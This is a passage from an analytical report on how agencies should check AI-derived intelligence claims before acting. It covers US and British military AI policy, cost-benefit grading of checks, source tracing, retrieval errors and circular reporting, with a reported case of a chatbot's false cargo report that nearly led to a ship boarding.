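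The memorandum's assurance pillar comes closest to addressing checking, but it covers only systems. The memorandum defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". It gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for "Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation". Verification here means checking that a system meets its requirements, so an agency could follow the whole memorandum and still not know whether the ship unloaded missile parts.

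The accountability pillar leaves this gap open. It makes commanders responsible, but the obligations it lists concern free speech, bias, surveillance and privacy, not accuracy. The best basis for checking claims is probably the definition of controllability, which includes monitoring a system's "outcomes" and correcting them. Someone who monitors outcomes will eventually find false claims, though perhaps after people have acted on them.

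Stricter rules may exist out of public view. The memorandum called for a classified annex and a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems, both due by 3 September.

### What went with NSM-25

NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which the Biden administration issued in October 2024, as Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) recounts. The White House complained that the older memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption", according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026).

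The framework of forbidden and high-impact AI uses issued with NSM-25 barred agencies from issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers. It also barred them from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people who accepted responsibility. NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework, and its public text contains no similar warning requirement.

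The one-line warning let readers know that a check might be missing, though it did not require anyone to check anything. An agency could keep the practice without an order from the president.

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the Biden framework sent advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing. Under NSPM-11, the national security agencies now test the models themselves and write assurance into their contracts. They know their missions better than a civilian body does, but they are also under orders to adopt the models quickly.

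Nguyen broadly supports the memorandum. He reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards, and he praises its standard for AI systems as precise. He also warns that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and that nobody has settled whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress decides which uses are lawful. He wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law. Critics put more weight on which comes first. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first", and the privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the text pays only "lip service" to civil liberties.

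The deadlines give the critics some support. Agencies had the same 120 days to speed up their purchase of new models and to submit methods for testing them, so the timetable does not put testing before buying. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), lawyers at Crowell & Moring expect the pillars to become contract terms. If they do, the contracts will show whether Nguyen's reading was too generous.

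### The Pentagon's strategy, targeting doctrine and weapons directive

Defense Secretary Hegseth had already put speed first in January 2026, in the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law, and considered moving too slowly a bigger risk than using imperfectly aligned AI. One of the strategy's seven flagship projects, Open Arsenal, aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours rather than years. If that intelligence describes a radar that doesn't exist, engineers will quickly build a useless jammer. The strategy doesn't require anyone to check the intelligence at any point.

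The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April but did not publish it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the new text describes current systems as ones in which a person initiates actions, and foresees systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would change the purpose of a check. At present, a person with doubts can decline to act, but a person monitoring the system would have to notice the error and intervene in time. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without providing them. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, adds that the doctrine cautions against over-reliance on AI results without human control. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

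The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, number 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the think tank CSIS before the latest revision in 2023, explains that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", though people often assume it guarantees one. Systems must also have been shown to work "under realistic conditions", according to the digest in Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. New weapons programmes have to pass a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions, which Breaking Defense found more helpful than restrictive.

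These tests are for weapons. A program that lists targets for a pilot is not a weapon, so even a strict reading of the directive does not require anyone to check the list. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies, also describes the directive's scope and depth as insufficient for current military AI.

In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. The new version was still not public at the end of that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of a Washington Post report. Press coverage up to early December contains no news of its release. The House version of the annual defence bill would also direct the Pentagon to update the directive, but the Arms Control Association says in *U.S. Senate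 Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the new rules' path through Congress is uncertain.

The Pentagon has written rules for checking AI-generated code, but similar rules are missing for AI-derived claims. Since 8 September its developers have had to treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical for security or safety, and the team must record which models and versions it used. The Pentagon could apply these rules, with little rewording, to a claim such as "this building is a command post".

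### What the analytic standards cover

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015) covers the content of finished analysis, so it applies more directly to individual claims than the other American rules do. Analysts must describe their sources, express and explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from their own assumptions and judgements, consider alternative explanations, argue clearly, and explain any change from earlier judgements. The directive's nine standards also include making accurate judgements, but it doesn't give a method for checking them.

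An analyst could apply most of this to AI-derived claims as written. If a language model summarised forty reports for her, the model is part of her method, and she should describe its limitations as she would a paid source's. But the directive doesn't mention AI, so whether she does this depends on her office. She could also technically satisfy the rule by describing the reports in the model's footnotes without opening them.

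A bigger gap is that the standards cover only analytic products. A row in a target list, an alert on a watch officer's screen or a chatbot's answer can lead to action without ever becoming part of such a product. The directive also requires analysis to be timely, and leaves managers to decide which takes priority when there isn't time to check a claim and still meet the deadline.

### Britain's rules and the talks in Geneva

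The British Ministry of Defence set out five principles for military AI in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, turns them into procedures that match effort to risk and make a senior officer in each major part of the department responsible for AI.

The principle of understanding is useful here because it requires the people concerned to appropriately understand a system's outputs as well as the system, and requires designers to make that possible. NSPM-11 contains no requirement as direct. But understanding an output doesn't establish that it is true. An officer may understand how a program arrived at "missile launcher, 79%" without knowing whether the truck is actually a crane. JSP 936 leaves the officer's unit to decide who checks.

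In September, a draft text at UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons would have required a person to verify military targets identified by AI before a strike. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which also relays the Washington Post, reports that the American and Russian delegations had that provision removed on the last day, along with requirements that systems work predictably and reliably. The final report still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). That is weaker than a duty to verify, since a commander can exercise judgement about a target without checking what it is.

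In November, states gave themselves two more years to propose rules on autonomous weapons, and those rules may be optional. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, but the talks require unanimity. For now, whoever is about to act on a claim mostly has to decide for themselves how much checking it needs.

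### Sort claims by what someone will do with them

The harm that a false claim can do depends on its use. Officials might respond to the claim "This ship is carrying missile parts" by putting the ship on a watch list, boarding it, or sinking it. An agency should therefore grade a claim together with a proposed action, and grade it again when someone proposes a different action. Otherwise, a claim that was checked only briefly because it was for a watch list can be used six weeks later to justify a missile strike, when everyone who reads it will assume that somebody checked it thoroughly.

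Four things determine the grade.

An agency should first consider the harm that acting on a false claim could cause, including harm to people outside the agency, such as a ship's crew or the family next door to a supposed command post. If it counts only its own losses, it will check too little.

Reversibility is how far a mistake can be undone. An official can take a ship off a watch list, or return seized cargo with an apology and compensation, but cannot bring back a crew who were killed.

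The time available for checking lasts until the action is no longer worth taking, which is often later than when a superior wants an answer. If a ship will be in port until Thursday, there are days to check, even if the superior's email sounds urgent.

A claim also needs more checking if an error in it would be hard to notice. If customs officers open a crate and find tractor parts, they know at once that the claim about it was false. If a missile destroys the crate, they may never find out. An error may also stay hidden when software wrongly sets aside an intercept. Hidden errors do more damage because they last longer. A false claim that costs $10,000 a day does $20,000 of harm if someone notices it in two days and $2 million if it takes 200.

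Here is how the grading might come out for four cases.

| Claim and proposed action | Harm if false | Can anyone undo it? | Time available | Would an error show? | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ship carries missile parts; put it on a watch list | Small | Yes | Days | Probably, at the next inspection | Read the cited source; check a sample in full |
| The same ship; board it at sea | Serious | Partly | Hours | Yes, once the crew opens the crates | Full check before boarding |
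| A building is a command post; bomb it | Deaths | No | Hours or days | Perhaps never | Full check by someone with power to stop the strike |
| A radar track is an incoming missile; shoot it down | Deaths, if it is an airliner | No | Seconds | Yes, too late | Test the system and set limits on its use beforehand |

In the last case no one has time to verify the individual claim, so the agency has to rely on validation. It must find out in advance how often the system confuses airliners with missiles, and keep it switched off where airliners fly if the error rate is too high.

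The US Department of Homeland Security already bases its checks on the consequences of a decision, but exceptions can weaken such rules. Its officers may not rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or seizures, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The department also requires human oversight where an output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. But under a recent revision, using AI translation and transcription doesn't count as relying on AI alone, even though a mistranslated phone call can get the wrong person arrested just as easily as a mistaken face match. The revision also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions, as long as the law and governmentwide policy allow it and the officer documents the reasons.

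### Compare the harm avoided with the cost of checking

Sorting gives a rough order. For claims in the middle, simple arithmetic helps. A check is worth making when

(chance the claim is false) × (chance the check catches it) × (harm avoided) > cost of checking and delay

Suppose a coastguard is about to board the ship because of an AI-derived claim. Boarding an innocent ship would cost $1 million in compensation, lost trade and diplomatic trouble. About 5% of such claims are false, and a proper check would catch 90% of the false ones. The expected benefit of checking is therefore 0.05 × 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $45,000.

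Checking uses an aircraft and an analyst's time, which together count as a loss of 8 units. There is also a 4% chance that the ship gets away with real missile parts during the delay. Stopping them is worth 300 units, so the expected loss from the delay is 0.04 × 300 = 12. The total is 20, well below 45, so the coastguard should check first.

If the plan is only to inspect the ship at its next port, a mistake might mean a loss of 100 units instead of 1,000. The benefit of the same check then falls to 4.5 units, less than the 20 it still takes to run, so the inspectors should go ahead without it.

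There are usually options between a full check and none, though, such as spending a few minutes reading the cited source. Suppose this catches half the false claims and costs 3 units. The table gives the expected benefit minus the cost when the claim has a 5% chance of being false.

| Harm if the claim is false | Quick check | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.5 | −15.5 |
| 400 | +7 | −2 |
| 1,000 | +22 | +25 |
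| 5,000 | +122 | +205 |

With these numbers, neither check is worth doing at a harm of 100. The quick check is the better choice from about 120 to 850, and the full check is better above that. An office can work out these thresholds once for each kind of claim, so that nobody has to calculate them when a decision is urgent.

A check can also reject a true claim. If it rejects 2% of true claims, and each rejection lets missile parts through for a loss of 300, the benefit of checking falls by 0.95 × 0.02 × 300 = 5.7. The check before boarding is still worthwhile, but an office with a very suspicious reviewer should subtract this loss before deciding that his thoroughness helps.

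Ranking claims this way makes a large difference when reviewers are scarce. The office with 2,000 claims a day, 3% of them false, has time for 240 checks. Suppose 100 of the claims could each do 1,000 units of harm if false, 400 could each do 100, and the other 1,500 could each do 5. Suppose also that reviewers catch 90% of the false claims they check. If they pick claims at random, they prevent about 478 units of harm a day. If they check the 100 most dangerous claims and spend their other 140 checks on the middle group, they prevent about 3,078, more than six times as much.

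Most of the claims left unchecked could do little harm. Grading claims needn't take reviewers much time if the person who proposes an action has to state it, since the action largely determines the potential harm. But that person has an interest in a low grade, so someone else should be able to raise it.

### Where the test misleads

The formula requires a rough estimate of how often the claims are false, and agencies often have none. They can instead work out how high that rate must be for checking to be worthwhile. In the boarding example, it must be above about 2.2%, because 20 ÷ (0.9 × 1,000) = 0.022. The coastguard then only has to judge whether the true rate is likely to be above that, which is much easier than naming an exact figure.

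If the error rate is uncertain, the coastguard should use the average of the possible rates. Suppose it thinks that the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. At 1% the full check is worth 9 units and isn't worth making. At 20% it is worth 180. The average is 94.5, so the coastguard should check. An officer who plans on the lower rate because the system has behaved well so far will skip a check that he needs. Measuring error rates properly starts with fully checking a few of the claims that don't need a full check under the formula.

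The estimated share of errors a check catches deserves as much suspicion. If a reviewer asks the same model whether its claim is true, the model may repeat its mistake, and the share caught could be 0.1 instead of 0.9. The benefit of checking before boarding would then fall from 45 to 5.

This calculation is even less reliable for rare catastrophes. Suppose a false warning could lead to a war that does 10 million units of harm. If the chance that the warning is false is one in 100,000, a check that catches 90% of errors is worth 90 units. If the chance is one in a million, the check is worth 9. The decision then depends on which probability is right, and there have been too few such warnings for anyone to measure it. Multiplying probability by harm also treats one loss of 10 million units as equal to 10 million losses of one unit, although a state can keep recovering from small losses and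 may never recover from a war.

For a short list of actions, then, it makes sense to drop the formula and require a check every time. The rules that came with NSM-25 did something like this for nuclear weapons by forbidding agencies to remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use them. An agency could add strikes near schools and hospitals, and any action against another nuclear power. The list has to be short, or officials under pressure will ask for waivers.

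The formula also goes wrong when many small decisions share one source of error. Suppose a system marks 400 ships for inspection in port, and each wrongful inspection costs 100 units. Taken one by one, none of the claims is worth a full check, because 4.5 is less than 20. But suppose all 400 claims depend on the same list of companies that supposedly buy missile parts, and there is a 5% chance that the list is wrong. The expected number of wrongful inspections is 20, the same as if the errors were independent, but the actual number will be either zero or 400. If the list is wrong, 400 crews lose a day in port, at a total cost of 40,000 units.

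Checking the list once, at a catch rate of 90%, is worth 0.05 × 0.9 × 40,000 = 1,800 units. That would justify having someone spend several weeks going through the company records, whereas checking the ships one at a time would cost 8,000 units. Before an office decides that a group of claims is too trivial to check, it should find out what they have in common, such as a list, a map, a translation of one technical term, or a recently updated model.

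### Take a reversible step while the check goes on

All this assumes there is time to check. If the ship were an hour from another country's waters, where the coastguard cannot follow, checking first would carry a 40% chance that real missile parts get away. The expected loss from the delay would be 0.4 × 300 = 120. Adding 8 for the check itself gives 128, far above the benefit of 45. On these numbers, the coastguard should board without checking and accept a 5% chance of being wrong.

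It could also ask the neighbouring country for permission to follow the ship, and keep a patrol aircraft overhead while analysts work. This changes the calculation if it counts as a loss of 10 units and cuts the chance of losing the missile parts from 40% to 2%.

| Option | Cost of watching | Cost of delay | Cost of the check | Harm avoided | Result compared with boarding at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
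| Board at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check first, without watching | 0 | 120 | 8 | 45 | −83 |
| Watch the ship and check | 10 | 6 | 8 | 45 | +21 |

By watching the ship, the coastguard can carry out a check that would otherwise be impractical. It may also gain evidence that was not in the original claim, such as the ship switching off its radio or meeting a smaller boat at night.

Most urgent decisions allow a reversible step. A network defender who suspects an intruder has taken over a computer can disconnect it without wiping it. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for a day before anyone seizes the account. An air commander with a doubtful warning can move crews to their aircraft without sending them up. In each case, it helps to ask which action would keep the options open until the check is done.

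Some steps are less reversible than they look. A crew that sees a patrol aircraft may throw its crates overboard, and then nobody will learn whether the claim was true. A base commander can move his aircraft back after a false warning, but the other side may already have reacted. Leaders should count an opponent's likely response among the possible harms of any step the opponent can see.

The Pentagon uses a version of this approach for weapons that shoot down drones. In a memo of 28 September, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Where tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim, conditional or time-limited approval while the longer paperwork continues. This seems sensible, since delay carries its own risk and the approval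 can lapse. But the memo also requires a signed explanation for every refusal, and ExecutiveGov mentions no such duty for approvals. If there is none, an unsure official with many requests to handle has a reason to approve them, because refusing takes more work.

Watching a ship has the same weakness. Removing a name from a watch list takes effort, and no one gets into trouble for leaving it there. The order to watch should therefore expire after a fixed time, say 72 hours, unless the person responsible for the check reports the result.

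## Trace the claim to its original sources

The coastguard example closely resembles a real case. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. US forces were about to board the ship when officials finally looked at the report more closely. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN on 18 September that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

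### How a chatbot's answer nearly led to a boarding

The analyst, at a special operations command, had intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. This reporting came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The analyst asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components.

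The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional product. This second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because most officers would hesitate to board a ship based on a chatbot's answer but are used to acting on standard reports.

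CNN relied on four unnamed sources, not all of whom supported every detail. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) follows CNN's wording closely enough to show which sources supported which details.

| Detail | Support |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding party |
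| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source, who said both |
| What the ship was really carrying | Unknown |
| Which chatbot the analyst used | Unknown |

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer either. Senators have since demanded investigations, but for now the public account depends on CNN's sources. The phrase about a war is one person's judgement of what might have followed a boarding, which could also have ended in a diplomatic protest.

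CNN could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told the network that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, which kind it was matters more for secrecy than for accuracy, since a government copy would probably make similar mistakes.

It is also unclear what exposed the error. In the Azerbaijani agency's version, officials "dug deeper into the report" and found that AI had helped to generate it. Schuler writes that they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They may have done both, but these are different checks. Learning that a chatbot wrote a report is a reason to doubt it, but officials have to read the intelligence about the manifest to find out whether the report misidentified the cargo. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as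 nuclear materials* adds that nobody has said which checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

The Biden-era rule that analysis based solely on AI output must carry a warning was probably still in force at the time, because Trump did not rescind it until 5 June. None of the accounts mentions a warning on the ship report. The analyst may not have known about the rule, or may have thought it did not apply because the chatbot had worked from real intelligence.

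### Five steps from the report back to the manifest

The ship report remains secret, so here is an invented one that fits the description:

*A Chinese cargo ship that left port on 2 April is now in the Gulf of Oman with 40 steel cylinders on board. The cylinders are centrifuge components for Iran's nuclear weapons program.*

Centrifuges are machines that enrich uranium. A reviewer can trace this report to its sources in five steps.

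1. **Split the report into single claims.** The reviewer separates every statement that could be false while the others are true. The two sentences above contain five: the ship left on 2 April, it is in the Gulf of Oman, it has 40 steel cylinders on board, the cylinders are centrifuge components, and they are for Iran's nuclear weapons program.
2. **Find the passage cited for each claim.** A document's title is not enough, because a 60-page document can contain a relevant word on page 3 and nothing else of use. If there is no passage, the claim has no source yet.
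3. **Open the original.** This means the manifest itself, or the transcript of the call, and not the chatbot's summary of it or another report that quotes it. If the original is in Chinese or Farsi, someone who reads the language should look at it.
4. **Ask whether the passage supports the claim.** It helps to read the passage first, write down what it establishes, and only then compare that with the report. Someone who reads the claim first will tend to find it in the passage.
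5. **Mark what is inference.** If no passage states the claim but someone concluded it from several, the report should identify the passages and explain who or what drew the conclusion.

The result for the invented report might look like this:

| Claim | What the original contains | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The ship left on 2 April | A port record with that date | Yes |
| It is in the Gulf of Oman | The ship's own radio broadcast, an hour old | Yes |
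| It has 40 steel cylinders on board | A line in the manifest: "40 steel cylinders" | Yes, if the manifest is honest |
| They are centrifuge components | A public article about centrifuges that contain steel cylinders | No |
| They are for Iran's nuclear weapons program | An intercepted call in which an Iranian buyer asks when "the cylinders" will arrive | No; he mentions neither the ship nor their purpose |

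The three claims that check out matter least. An officer who spot-checked the date and the position would have trusted the report more, even though nothing in it justified a boarding.

Splitting the report would have singled out the two claims on which the boarding depended, but would not have stopped the boarding by itself. Looking for a cited passage would have stopped it if the chatbot had cited none. In the invented case the chatbot did cite passages, so the reviewer would have found the error at the fourth step, when comparing the claims with the article and the call. If the reviewer had let the claims stand but marked them as inference, the commander would have read that a chatbot had guessed the purpose of some steel cylinders, and would probably have asked for more information before sending aircraft.

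In the real case, the third and fourth steps seem most likely to have worked. CNN's sources say that the chatbot misidentified the material and that the analyst had the intelligence about the manifest. But that intelligence may have been vague. If it contained only a product code, for example, the reviewer would have learned only that no source identified the cargo, not that it was harmless. That would still have been a good reason to delay the boarding and ask someone who knew the code.

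Tracing this report's five claims takes 25 minutes, at five minutes each. Most of that time could be spent on the last two claims, because the boarding does not depend on the departure date.

It is best to trace a claim before anyone uses AI to format the text, because a rewrite can drop a "possibly", merge two sentences that had different footnotes, or detach a footnote. The analyst should therefore keep the question, the name and version of the model, the passages it received, its first answer and the final text, so that a second person can repeat the tracing without asking the analyst what happened.

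Tracing a claim can show that its sources support it, but not that the claim is true. A source may be out of date, or an adversary may have planted it.

### What retrieval improves and what it leaves wrong

The chatbot in the ship case apparently drew on stored documents instead of answering from its training alone, a method called retrieval.

Retrieval lets a model use documents that are newer than its training data or too secret to have been included in it. It also reduces invented references and gives reviewers sources to check. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) measured its benefit in legal research by putting about 200 questions to commercial tools that search legal databases. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Depending on the tool, 17% to 33% of answers were hallucinations, compared with 43% for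 GPT-4 without a legal database. Retrieval helped but did not eliminate hallucinations, even though some suppliers had advertised their tools as free of hallucinated citations.

A remaining kind of failure is a real source that does not support the claim. The article about centrifuges exists and its link works, so a reviewer who only checks that the link opens will accept the citation.

Retrieval can also leave out contrary evidence. Suppose the collection includes a customs form that describes the 40 cylinders as oxygen bottles for hospitals, but the form ranks twenty-third and the model receives only twenty passages. The answer could then be wrong even though every citation in it is accurate. The five steps will not find the form, because they start from what the answer cites. The reviewer also has to look at passages the system fetched but did not cite, and at those that ranked just below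 the cut-off. For an important claim, the reviewer should also search again with the conclusion left out, for example using "steel cylinders" and the ship's name but not "centrifuges".

A model can also combine accurate passages into a false conclusion. The manifest mentions cylinders, the caller wants cylinders, and some centrifuges contain cylinders, but it doesn't follow that these are the same cylinders. This kind of error fits the account from CNN's sources better than plain invention does, since they say the chatbot combined public and secret material before it reached its conclusion. It is the hardest of these errors to catch, because each source looks fine on its own. The reviewer has to identify what connects the passages, such as a shared serial number or the buyer's name on the manifest, and find a source for that connection too.

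How often citations fail depends on the subject and on how strictly the testers count. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Kevin Wu and colleagues found that even with web search, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave medical answers in which about 30% of individual statements were not supported by the sources it cited. Nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries grade AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers.

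AI search tools often fail to identify the source of a text even when they are given an excerpt from it. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) gave eight search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong.

None of these tests involved intelligence work, and suppliers have since replaced the models. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that recent frontier models are less likely to make things up but can still make mistakes. An agency can estimate its own system's error rate by tracing a random sample of, say, 200 cited statements to their sources.

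Even a low error rate adds up over a report. If each statement has a 5% chance of lacking support, and the errors are unrelated, a report with five statements has a 23% chance of containing at least one that its sources do not support. At 10% per statement the chance is 41%, and at 30% it is 83%. The medical results suggest that errors are related, since they were concentrated in about half the answers. This helps reviewers a little, because one bad citation in an answer is a reason to check the rest more closely.

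### The sourcing rules in Intelligence Community Directive 206

US intelligence agencies have had rules about citations for years. Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (2015), supplements the analytic standards in Directive 203. It requires analysts to give sources for all significant information on which a product's judgements depend. It provides for three things:

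- Source reference citations are endnotes that identify the item behind a statement, so that a reader with the right access can find it.
- Source descriptors are short notes on the quality of a source, such as how the person knows what he reports, whether he has a motive to lie, and how old the information is.
- A source summary statement describes the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together, and explains which of them matter most to the main judgements. The directives encourage analysts to include one but do not always require it.

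An analyst who conscientiously applied these rules to the invented ship report would have had to state in the descriptor for the centrifuge article that the article has nothing to do with this ship. The analyst would also have had to explain in the summary statement that the main judgement depends on a conclusion no source contains.

But analysts can follow these rules without opening a document, because a chatbot can supply correctly formatted endnotes and write the descriptors and summary statement. The directive predates chatbots, so it does not explain how to cite one. The model is part of the method, not a source, so the endnotes should cite the manifest and the call, and the summary statement should disclose that a model connected them.

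Like Directive 203, this one covers only analytic products. Public accounts of the ship case call the document a "standard intelligence report", which is too vague to tell whether the directive applied. If it did, either the analyst did not follow it or the report had citations that nobody read.

### Circular reporting

*Circular reporting* happens when information from one original source returns through several channels and people count it as several sources. Intelligence services were making this kind of mistake long before chatbots. Before the Iraq war, the Pentagon's intelligence agency sent out almost 100 reports on Iraqi biological weapons from a single defector, codenamed Curveball, according to the presidential commission that examined the failure in 2005. American officers had barely met him, and he later admitted that he had lied. Anyone who counted the reports instead of their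 sources would have thought there was plenty of evidence.

The press coverage of the Chinese ship has the same structure. SC Media's *AI intelligence report falsely identifies weapons on Chinese ship* cites Security Affairs and credits CNN with first reporting the story. A reader who finds a dozen articles about the ship has still found only one investigation with four unnamed sources. Those four may not be independent either, since they could all have learned of the episode from the same internal email.

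Details also changed in the retelling, even though professional journalists retold the story within days. TechRadar's headline says "nuclear arms on board", while CNN wrote of components. CNN attributes "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to one person, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes them to two people. The Indian Express article also says the analyst fed the secret intercepts to the chatbot, while CNN says the chatbot combined them with public information. The Indian Express version suggests training analysts in what to paste into a chatbot, while CNN's suggests looking at what the chatbot can reach by itself.

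Bayes' rule, in the odds form that data-fusion systems use, shows how large the mistake is. Suppose that before any report arrives, the chance that a ship like this carries weapons parts is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If a report then arrives that is five times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 5 to 9, a probability of 5 ÷ 14, or about 36%.

A second report arrives with the same conclusion. If it comes from an independent source of the same quality, the odds multiply by five again. If it merely repeats the first, it would reach the same conclusion whether or not the claim was true, so the odds don't change. Some cases fall in between, such as a second analyst who used the same intercepted call but also had a new photograph. Only the photograph counts as new evidence, and the table assumes that it is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it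 is false.

| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| First report | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| First report and a repeat of it | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| First report and one that adds only a photograph | 7.5 to 9 | 45% |
| First report and an independent one | 25 to 9 | 74% |

An officer who mistakes a repeat of the first report for an independent report will give the claim a 74% probability when he should give it 36%. If he makes the same mistake with a second repeat, he will give it 93%. At that point many commanders would consider the matter settled, although they have the same evidence as they had after the first report.

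### How AI text becomes its own source

Language models make circular reporting easier because their output can end up among the documents they search. Suppose officials had not rechecked the ship report and it had gone into a database. A month later, another analyst asks whether any ships have carried nuclear components to the Middle East. The system retrieves a passage from the report, the model's output is yes, and the citation leads to a real intelligence report in the proper format.

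The search ranks the false sentence about a ship with nuclear components above the manifest line about steel cylinders because it resembles the analyst's question much more closely. If three daily summaries have also mentioned the report, four of the twenty passages the model receives may repeat the error, each displacing a passage that might have contradicted it.

People used to notice some repeated reports by eye. Two reports that misspelled a harbour's name in the same way, or gave the same odd figure, probably had the same origin. When a model rewrites a report, it corrects the spelling and changes the wording, so the copies no longer look alike.

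An agency can therefore number each original item, such as a call, a photograph or a manifest, when it arrives, and attach that number to everything later derived from it. Analysts then count the different numbers behind a claim instead of the documents. In the example, the report and the three summaries would all lead back to the same manifest line, call and article. The database should also mark AI-written passages and leave them out of searches for evidence by default. Analysts could still read them for ideas, but would have to go to the originals for support.

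Secrecy makes this harder because services hide who their sources are, even from their own analysts and allies. Two reports from different agencies may come from the same person without any reader being able to tell. The service that runs the source can partly solve this by stating in the second report that it comes from the same source as the first, without naming him. If the source sells his story to two services that don't compare their sources, neither can do this.

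## Check that the data are current and have not been planted

Tracing checks whether a claim matches its source, but the source itself may be out of date or deliberately misleading. In the ship example, the report could repeat "40 steel cylinders" exactly as the manifest has it and still be wrong. The ship may have unloaded the cylinders on the way, so that the manifest was right on 2 April but wrong three weeks later. Or the shipper may have written "steel cylinders" to hide what was in the crates.

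Outdated data and planted data need different checks. Most outdated records were once true and nobody is trying to hide the error, so a reviewer can usually find it by checking dates and getting a newer observation. An adversary who plants a record chooses its date, format and wording, and may have planted a second source that agrees with it.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not released its report. The fullest public account is Bloomberg's, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg about a series of small failures, any of which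 someone could have caught.

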